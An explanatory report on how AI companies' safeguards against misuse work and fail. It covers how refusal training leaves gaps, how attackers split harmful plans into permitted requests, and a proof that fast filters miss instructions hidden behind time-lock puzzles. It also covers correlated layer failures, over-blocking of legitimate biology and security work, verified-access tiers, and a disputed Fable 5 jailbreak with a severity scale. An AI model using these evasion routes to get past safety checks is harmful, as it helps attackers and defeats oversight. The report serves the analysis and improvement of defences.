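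The defender can adapt too, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they redesigned Anthropic's classifiers. A company can also watch for people searching for an attack that works. Davies and colleagues found that developing their attack set off many flags, and they recommend monitoring many interactions together. Monitoring helps for the same reason that bans help against repeated attempts, because an attacker who must experiment on the live product risks being caught before the attack is ready.

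### Why refusal training leaves gaps

Two older papers on models that are now outdated help explain why a model with refusal training may still answer a harmful request. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and when a prompt brings these goals into conflict, the model sometimes follows the instructions.

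The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its skills from a wide range of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. It may therefore understand and answer a harmful request in a form that its safety training never covered. This may be why Anthropic's training on known jailbreaks didn't carry over reliably to new settings.

Developers can narrow this mismatch by extending safety training to more settings. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has added training tasks modelled on real cybersecurity work, so that the model practises acting safely over a long task as well as declining to answer a single question. But each generation of models also gains new skills that safety training has to cover.

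Competing objectives are harder to remove, because people want models that try to be helpful. OpenAI's "safe completions" method, introduced with GPT-5, may ease the conflict by giving the model an option between full compliance and refusal. It trains the model to help as much as it safely can, for instance with a general answer that leaves out dangerous details.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes another weakness, identified by Qi and colleagues (2024): safety training often changes mainly the first few tokens of a model's answer. Each token depends partly on what the model has already written, so an answer that begins with a refusal will probably continue as one. But if an attack gets the model past the opening, the training may do little to stop what follows. The paper also cites Lee and colleagues (2024), who found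 that one common training method made a model avoid toxic material without removing its underlying knowledge.

Safeguards that keep checking throughout the answer partly make up for this, because they can still stop an answer that starts badly. OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 for its larger models, Sol and Terra. Like Anthropic's probe, they read the model's internal activations. If the activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the system stops showing the answer to the user while a separate check examines it, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

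### Long conversations

Refusal training can also weaken as a conversation goes on. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules. The company also admitted that its classifiers sometimes let harmful answers through because they rated the material as less serious than it was.

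A person in distress can weaken the safeguards simply by continuing to talk, without intending an attack, so companies can't focus only on stopping determined attackers.

A week after the admission, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* later reported OpenAI's claim that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations.

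Some warning signs appear only across separate conversations. A person might reveal an intention to hurt someone on Monday and ask a question that seems innocent on Thursday. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's solution. A model writes short notes about serious safety concerns, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time in later chats.

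In OpenAI's tests, this update and related training improved the rate of safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests spanning several conversations, the rates improved by 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, with 70% of responses still unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, with 10% still unsafe.

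Later results show that a gain in one model does not always last. OpenAI tested several models in long simulated conversations designed to be difficult, and measured the share of their messages that followed its policies. On mental health, the rate rose from 82.0% for GPT-5.5 to 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On self-harm, it fell from 97.7% for the older GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol in both short and longer interactions.

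When OpenAI announced the notes in May 2026, they covered only self-harm and harm to others, and the company was still considering similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. By September, OpenAI had extended its cyber monitoring to cover more earlier activity, but only for users it rated as high-risk.

### Harmless parts of a harmful plan

An attacker may not need a jailbreak. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that a knowledgeable attacker can reconstruct a forbidden answer from several permitted ones. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can divide a harmful task between models that are each safe on their own.

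Both papers are about older models, but the problem remains. In 2025, the espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 split its attacks into innocent-looking tasks. The threats OpenAI plans for with Astra include permitted steps that are harmful in combination and spread over several sessions, accounts or products.

A better classifier doesn't necessarily stop an attacker who splits a plan into harmless requests. Blocking a request that is harmless by itself counts as a false positive, so the attacker's chance of being blocked depends on the false positive rate. Suppose a plan consists of 50 such requests and the classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in 2,000. The chance that it blocks at least one of the 50 is 1 − 0.9995⁵⁰, or about 2.5%. The chance would be higher for subjects such as virology and exploit writing, where false positives are more common. But a company that deliberately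 raised the false positive rate would also block more students and researchers.

This also weakens the argument that long tasks favour the defender. A fifty-step task is very hard if each step needs a jailbreak, but not if the model is supposed to help with every step. The attacker must still know how to divide the work and combine the results, so the method helps experts more than novices. It may therefore be a greater concern in cybersecurity, where capable groups already exist, than in the case of a novice trying to make a known biological weapon.

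Companies respond by reviewing multiple requests together. OpenAI assesses the cyber risk of whole operations and campaigns, and its account reviews look for repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for vulnerabilities in bulk. This can work well when all the requests come from one account, but it is much harder when the attacker uses several companies' models or an open-weight model, because no company sees the whole plan.

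### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a filter cannot always protect a model that has much more computing power than the filter. In their setup, the filter reads each prompt before it reaches an untrusted model. The filter's developers may question the model during training, but the working filter can't see inside it. The filter must also accept nearly all prompts from some innocent source, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

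Finally, the filter must be faster than the model. A company with a trustworthy filter as capable as the untrusted model would have little reason to use that model.

Their main theorem, stated informally, assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Then, for any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough, there exist a model and a second source, about as fast as the first, whose prompts can make the model produce harmful answers. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

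A time-lock puzzle is a problem that its maker can solve quickly but that takes everyone else a long series of steps. The one in the proof is:

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two large secret primes, p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. To calculate f, most people must start with r and square it t times, keeping the remainder each time. Someone who knows the primes can first replace the exponent 2^t with a usually far smaller number, its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

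If p = 3 and q = 11, then n = 33. With r = 2 and t = 5, repeated squaring gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4. Someone who knows the primes can reduce the exponent 2⁵ = 32 to 12, its remainder after division by 20. Then 2¹² = 4,096, which also leaves 4 after division by 33. The shortcut saves almost no work with numbers this small, but it would save nearly all of it if t were a billion.

In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful instruction behind such a puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and find the instruction, but the filter does not.

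The proof assumes that nobody can find a similar shortcut without the primes, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers generally believe this but have not proved it. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break this puzzle, although other researchers have built time-lock puzzles that might withstand one. Two further theorems cover a model that secretly cooperates with the attacker. They rely on weaker assumptions and show that much more powerful filters also fail.

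A related theorem covers filters that check answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. It applies when harm is hard to recognise from the answer alone. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of client. The theorem is less relevant to instructions for making a known weapon, because a specialist can usually recognise them.

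We can learn little from these theorems about how well today's filters work. They prove that a troublesome model exists, but the researchers concede that the one they constructed may behave in a contrived way. The proof doesn't show whether GPT or Claude would behave like it, how many real attacks a filter misses, or what resources an attack would take. The researchers respond that security flaws that seemed artificial have later caused real losses, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) extends the idea to an attack on filters in commercial products.

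The theorem about prompts is most relevant to the fast classifiers that companies run on all their traffic, because the slower second stage checks only what these classifiers flag.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model, and that a system's intelligence and judgement belong together. This is a good argument for continuing to improve refusal training and for using probes that read a model's activations, which the theorem does not cover. It is a weaker argument against filters, because a filter that can never catch everything is still useful if it stops most attacks and makes the rest harder.

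### Layers that fail together

The usual answer to imperfect safeguards is to layer them, an approach called defence in depth. Suppose a company has three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

Even a small overlap in what the layers miss can let many more attacks through. Suppose 1% of attacks beat every layer because of a shared blind spot and the remaining failures are independent. Each layer still misses 10% in total, but about 1.1% of attacks get past all three, 11 times as many as if all failures were independent. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would only reduce this to about 1.0%. These figures are averages over a fixed set of attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker will look for the blind spot.

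OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are rare evidence of how much two checks overlap. OpenAI published the share of dangerous test cases that its monitor caught from the prompt, from the model's answer, and overall. The overall rate is higher than the other two, so it presumably counts a case as caught if either check flagged it. The table converts these rates into misses and adds the figure expected if the two checks failed independently.

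| Subject | Missed in the prompt | Missed in the answer | Missed by both, if independent | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

In both subjects, the monitor missed about four times as many cases as it would have if the two checks had failed independently. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer hardly helped, since the answer check alone missed 20.2%. It isn't surprising that the checks missed many of the same cases, because the same system does both. OpenAI chose difficult and borderline cases, so these miss rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. But they show that multiplying the miss rates of two similar safeguards can greatly underestimate how often both fail.

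### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI tries to make its layers of safeguards fail on different attacks. For biology, it trains Astra's refusals separately from the classifiers and from the offline checks that examine conversations afterwards. While Astra is answering, OpenAI runs a two-stage monitor like the one for GPT-5.5, along with activation classifiers for higher-risk uses, which it introduced with GPT-5.6. It then uses account reviews and offline detection to look for patterns across exchanges.

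This design is much better than several copies of one classifier, but the layers still have a lot in common. AISI's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 got past both the model's refusals and the real-time monitors, so expert attackers can beat several layers at once. An activation classifier also depends on the same model that failed to refuse, so if an attack hides its harmful meaning from the model, the activations may contain little sign of it.

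All the layers also follow OpenAI's view of what is dangerous. On OpenAI's own biology tests, Astra alone responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones. SecureBio then tested a version with safeguards, which refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had listed as ones a model should refuse. The difference doesn't prove that the safeguards failed, because SecureBio and OpenAI may disagree about which requests are dangerous, and some of the answers may have been fairly harmless. But if OpenAI's policy permits a request that it should forbid, extra layers that enforce the same policy won't block it.

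Account-level enforcement can limit repeated attempts, but it partly relies on the other layers to detect them. An attacker whose first attempts set off alarms may lose the account, but someone who already has a jailbreak that the monitors don't detect may never trigger the rule about five blocked attempts. Bans are therefore better at stopping people from developing an attack than from using a finished one.

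Trusted access creates another way for several layers to fail together. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the looser setting for verified defenders. A criminal who takes over a verified account gets those looser safeguards without a jailbreak. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue, and it still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests.

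Offline detection may be the layer least likely to miss the same attacks as the others, because it can use evidence they lack, such as a pattern over weeks of activity. However, it acts after the model has answered. OpenAI may still have time to close an attacker's account during a cyberattack that takes hundreds of steps, but a ban the next day is too late if the user needed only one dangerous answer about biology.

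## What do strict safeguards cost legitimate users?

A company can make a classifier catch more attacks by lowering the danger score at which it blocks an exchange, but the classifier will then block more harmless work too. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and an undisguised request for help with a weapon scores 85. If the threshold is 80, an attacker whose disguise lowers the score by ten points gets an answer. If the threshold is 50, the disguised request is still blocked. But some ordinary questions about vaccines may score between 50 and 80, and the lower threshold blocks those too.

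Dangerous requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier's flags are usually wrong. Suppose ten exchanges in a million are harmful, and the classifier catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 0.05% of the harmless ones. That makes about 500 false flags, so only 9 of 509 flags, or under 2%, are correct. If catching the tenth means doubling the false positive rate, the company blocks another 500 harmless exchanges to stop one harmful one.

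Wrongly flagging legitimate users may do little harm compared with a biological attack but a lot compared with a phishing email. The harm also depends on how the company responds to a flag. Blocking an answer may waste a few minutes of an innocent person's time, but a company that banned everyone it flagged would lose more than 50 innocent customers for each attacker.

### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

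Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any of its earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get past the classifiers. The margin limits the harm from weak jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets only slightly past what the classifiers allow reaches material that was probably harmless anyway.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four categories. The table shows how it meant Fable 5's classifiers to treat them in July 2026.

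| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
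| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, reverse-engineering malware | Allow |

Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders, but high-risk dual use is usually legitimate if the system's owner agreed to it. Much of what the safety margin catches is low-risk dual use, which Anthropic does not consider highly concerning. The margin also catches some benign work, and the classifier that Anthropic added after Fable 5's suspension in June flagged routine coding and debugging even more often.

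In Anthropic's own apps, a false positive does less harm because an older model answers the blocked request. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had set up this fallback themselves. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% on the GPQA Diamond science test when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The older model could evidently handle most of those questions. It is a poorer substitute on work that only Fable can do, and that work is presumably why a customer would pay for it.

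### Almost all of biology

Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company did this deliberately, because the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. A more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad block gave other users earlier access and let Anthropic start selling the model sooner, but much of the burden fell on biology users.

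*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small, unsigned test from June, gives an idea of how broad the block was. Fable refused 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, while Opus 4.8 answered them all. Fable refused all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 on virology. It answered every question on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Fifteen questions per subject is a very small sample, but 15 refusals out of 15 is unlikely to be chance, and the result fits Anthropic's own description.

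Anthropic said at launch that the fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Tech Jack Solutions. That average covers all customers, so a biology teacher could still run into the block almost every day.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier, describing harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. In Anthropic's own tests, the retrained classifier reduced biology blocks by 85%. Users could now get Fable's help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. Molecular design, virology and toxicology remained blocked, and Anthropic conceded that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

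Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally react to harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate and cites no outside test. The 85% figure doesn't measure how much protection remains, because harmful requests are so rare that a serious loss of protection would barely change the number of blocks. In the invented example above, an 85% cut in false alarms would leave about 75. The classifier would flag 84 exchanges in total if it still caught nine harmful ones, and 80 if it now caught only five.

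FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, but it ran that test in July, before the August rewrite of the classifier. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* mentioned tests of the cyber safeguards by two outside organisations and automated testing by Gray Swan, but no outside test of the biology safeguards. There is therefore very little independent evidence that the August classifier is as robust as the old one. There is also no sign that it is much weaker, and a classifier can stop blocking harmless questions, such as those about giraffes, without helping anyone make a weapon.

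### What researchers complain about

The biologists' complaint is partly about what Anthropic advertised. *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* (pharmaphorum) reports that the company promoted Fable 5 for drug discovery at its launch and soon faced a backlash over rerouted biology and chemistry questions.

The restriction looks more awkward because Anthropic decides which outside scientists may use its best model for a kind of work that it also does itself. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports results from its Mythos and Opus models, and acknowledges that life-science research was blocked in its most capable model at the time. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* adds that the company has a physical laboratory and plans early-stage drug research.

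The safety argument is still serious, because legitimate research can look a lot like weapons work. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

Strict safeguards can also obstruct legitimate security researchers. Reclaim Security, which sells security products, says a model's default safeguards often misclassify defenders' research as the work of attackers. The company was announcing its admission to Anthropic's access programme, so it had a reason to stress the value of admission, but Anthropic broadly agrees. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work".

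Defenders who can't use the best models lose substantial help in finding vulnerabilities. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos to organisations that secure critical software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that these organisations found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The total comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in reporting a large number, and other tools would surely have found some of the same flaws.

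Strict safeguards also make outside scrutiny harder. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared only in a separate log, which evaluators had to search to learn which model had done the work.

### Checking the user as well as the request

The text of a request often doesn't show who is asking or why, and trusted access addresses that problem. In October 2026, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program and divided the programme into three tiers. It tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges, all cyber operations with several stages.

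| Access | Who may qualify | What it unlocks | Result of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special access | Any customer | Nothing extra | All blocked at the first prompt |
| Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Incident investigation, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | 46 blocked at some point, 4 succeeded |
| Red Team Access | Company and government red teams, security testing firms | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | None blocked, 34 succeeded |
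| Specialized Access | A few organisations authorised to test high-risk systems, reviewed with the US government | Work on systems such as power grids and flight software | No separate result |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time without any safeguards. The rate in the Red Team tier was 68%, so the classifiers gave no protection on these tasks, though Anthropic still blocks the most destructive acts in that tier, such as deploying ransomware. Safety there depends on admitting the right people and noticing if they misbehave. The Defense Access result shows that most attack operations stay blocked in the Defense Access tier, but not how often the classifiers still interrupt genuine defensive work, which a customer would want to know.

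Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Participants get Claude Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research, while the model's other safeguards stay in place. OpenAI runs a comparable program for selected institutions that have service agreements with it. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company reviews applicants' biosafety and security controls, among other things, and admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers. OpenAI also offers verified cybersecurity defenders a looser setting, Daybreak Blue.

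These programmes make a verified account worth stealing. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of being taken over in a given year. With 100 accounts, the chance of at least one takeover is about 10%. With 10,000 accounts, the company should expect about ten takeovers. Stronger login security lowers the risk for each account, but the expected number of takeovers still grows as the programme admits more people, so the company must continue to trade off access against safety.

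A dishonest employee of an approved company could misuse its access without stealing anything. Red Team members may test only systems they have permission to test, but a model can't easily verify that permission. Anthropic therefore requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. When the tiers opened, however, it made an exception for organisations already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without data retention. Until the system of customer-held logs was ready, some users with the loosest safeguards could also leave the fewest records. Careful selection of those organisations may have kept the risk small, but the exception removed a check that matters most when selection fails.

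Verification also leaves out some honest people. Anthropic lets independent researchers and bug bounty hunters apply for Defense Access, but Red Team Access is for organisations only, and a review can take weeks. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only certain US organisations could use it. A skilled researcher working alone in another country may have to rely on a weaker model, even with an excellent reason for a request.

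### Does frustration loosen safeguards?

Complaints have changed safeguards, sometimes within days. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards on work related to developing advanced language models, and AI researchers objected strongly. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and decided to make the safeguards visible. This let users see what was happening to their requests, but it did not require the company to block fewer of them.

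By September, Anthropic was presenting better safeguards and lower prices as a response to customer feedback. It said Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, partly because customers could now use the model to find software vulnerabilities. That rule change would reduce the number of blocks even if the classifier were no better at telling attackers from defenders. The new rule is looser, because attackers can look for flaws too, but it may well be sensible, since defenders need to find flaws to fix them and Fable still wouldn't write exploits.

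A classifier that better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests blocks less harmless work without missing more attacks. Scale AI's *Fortress*, an older benchmark, tests for this by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. Among models that are now outdated, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of 13 out of 100 but refused 21% of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 refused under 1% but had a risk score of 74. A lower risk score doesn't always come with more refusals, however. Claude Opus 4, in its reasoning mode, had a lower risk score than Claude 3.5 Haiku (25 against 30) and also refused fewer harmless prompts (2% against 13%). Developers can therefore reduce false positives without giving up protection, at least against a fixed set of prompts.

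Anthropic's recent announcements cover only one half of this comparison, the change in blocked requests that customers notice. Help Net Security reported in November that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic considered the safeguards equally robust. If these cuts and the earlier ones applied to the same traffic, together they would have reduced cyber blocks by 84% since the summer and biology blocks by 91% since launch.

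Some of that fall was inevitable, because Anthropic knowingly started with too wide a margin and said it would narrow it. Anthropic has also said that making cyber safeguards both strong and precise enough is a major challenge. But companies have a stronger incentive to reduce false positives than missed attacks, because customers notice a false positive at once and can take their business elsewhere, while a missed attack may never come to light. To show that it has improved a classifier and not just relaxed it, a company would have to run the same attacks on the old and new versions, publish both miss rates, and let outside experts look for new attacks on the version it intends to sell.

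## How serious is a given jailbreak, and who decides?

An outside expert who finds a new attack still has to persuade someone that it matters. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed so sharply about one jailbreak that customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks. The two sides had no shared standard for judging how serious it was. Since then, Anthropic and an industry body have each published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks.

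### Fable 5's suspension and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of Project Glasswing partners the less restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

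However, CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank, reports, citing Anthropic's own safety document for the model, that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Within days, UK AISI extended it to long tasks in which the model works as an agent. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement, because a jailbreak can work on long tasks without unlocking most of a domain, but it means the company knew at launch that skilled attackers could make some progress against its safeguards.

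On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called officials in the Trump administration. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon shared a report on how its researchers had bypassed the safeguards and reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its motives puzzled many people. It told Axios only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

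Accounts of that Friday differ. An official said the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS describes the directive as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

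Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote of "significant progress". Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the technique in Amazon's report, and said the classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

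### The dispute over Amazon's finding

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's statement of 12 June described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and already known, and didn't mention the exploit code. The company disclosed the code's existence on 30 June.

Anthropic's main argument was that the attacker gained nothing. It reported that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked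 questions that ordinary defenders would ask and that the model was supposed to answer. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine also judged the jailbreak minor at most, while admitting it knew little about the details.

Officials put more weight on the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that the administration didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

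Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what the researchers had obtained, which was apparently very little, while the officials seem to have worried about what someone else might obtain through the same gap. On 12 June, nobody could say how far that gap extended. This was a fair reason to want a quick investigation but a weaker one for a sweeping order, because every leading model has narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop essentially all new releases, and test results from the past two years suggest it was right.

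### What anyone checked independently

Anthropic made the comparison with weaker models itself and hasn't described how it prompted them. The prompts matter because a model finds a flaw much more easily if someone has already pointed it to the right piece of code. Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Moussouris, whose outside opinion of it is informed but based on reading the report rather than repeating the tests.

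CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards "and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is the best independent evidence in the case, though it comes second-hand and without figures. It also concerns the strength of the safeguards, so it can't settle whether Amazon's finding would have helped an attacker. If Anthropic has reported CAISI's view correctly, Commerce Department researchers praised the same safeguards whose failure had led the department to restrict the model.

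The figure of over 99% also comes from Anthropic, and it covers only the reported technique. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 in its July test. This gives some further reassurance, but FAR.AI used general techniques and didn't design the test to check this repair.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic sorted jailbreaks into three grades. A minor jailbreak gets an attacker into the safety margin or just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour. The most serious grade is the universal jailbreak.

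Anthropic expects to see many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. It usually rates the narrow ones as low to moderate in severity, because each lets an attacker do only one thing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target high-risk subjects. Severity depends largely on the behaviour a jailbreak unlocks. One that only let an attacker find unknown flaws in the software that runs hospitals would be narrow but very serious.

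Anthropic called Amazon's finding minor. That grade fits the vulnerabilities, since the company counts finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk dual use. It fits the exploit code less well, because Fable's classifiers were supposed to block exploit development. Anthropic responds that any of the other models could have written this particular exploit. By that reasoning, the grade depends on both how far the request got past the safeguards and what else is available to the attacker. A useful scale should rate these separately.

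### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's draft scale, published soon after Fable's return, does separate them. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners are helping develop it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

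The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Graders score a jailbreak on four measures and add the scores to get its level. The table lists the measures and applies them to Amazon's finding, first as Anthropic described it and then as the officials did. The entries are estimates because the officials gave few details.

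| Measure | What raises the score | Anthropic's account | Officials' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker well beyond existing tools | Zero, because weaker models gave the same results | High, if the gap led to abilities that only Mythos has |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or types of attack | Not scored | Uncertain, but higher if the finding wasn't isolated |
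| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who knows the technique can mount an attack with little effort | Not scored | Probably high, because the prompting took little skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique | Not scored | Probably high, because others could think of it |
| Result | | CJS-0 | Well above CJS-0 |

Anthropic's column is mostly empty because, under the rules, a grader who gives a jailbreak zero for capability gain stops there and records it as informational. The whole disagreement is therefore about the capability gain score. Anthropic also told officials that the technique was relatively simple. This helped its case on capability gain, but for anyone who scored the gain above zero, simplicity would raise the other scores.

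Capability gain and ease of weaponisation are easy to confuse because both involve expertise. Capability gain is about expertise in hacking. A jailbreak gets the maximum score of 4 if it produces work at the level of a domain expert or greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. It scores lower if the model mixes good results with many bad ones, because the attacker then needs expertise to tell them apart. Ease of weaponisation is about skill with language models, such as the patience and ingenuity needed to keep a jailbreak working.

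The special rule for zero is necessary because adding scores on this scale amounts to multiplying the risks behind them. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, which makes the scale roughly logarithmic. If each point triples the risk, for example, a jailbreak with two extra points for capability gain and one for discoverability is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, times as risky. Multiplying makes sense because risk depends on both how much harm an attack does and how likely it is. But a score of zero only multiplies the risk by one, so without the special rule, a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still reach a high level because it was famous and easy to use.

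Graders may raise a jailbreak's level above the calculated one, but they may not lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when a single output is severe enough, when a fix is unlikely soon, or when the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with other known weaknesses. This is a sensible precaution in case the formula misses something. It would do little to correct a capability gain wrongly scored as zero, because the company that gave the score would also decide whether to raise the level.

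### How Log4Shell's score would change

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that a huge number of Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021. If an attacker had jailbroken an AI model that month and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have known about an undefended way into computers all over the world.

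Now suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

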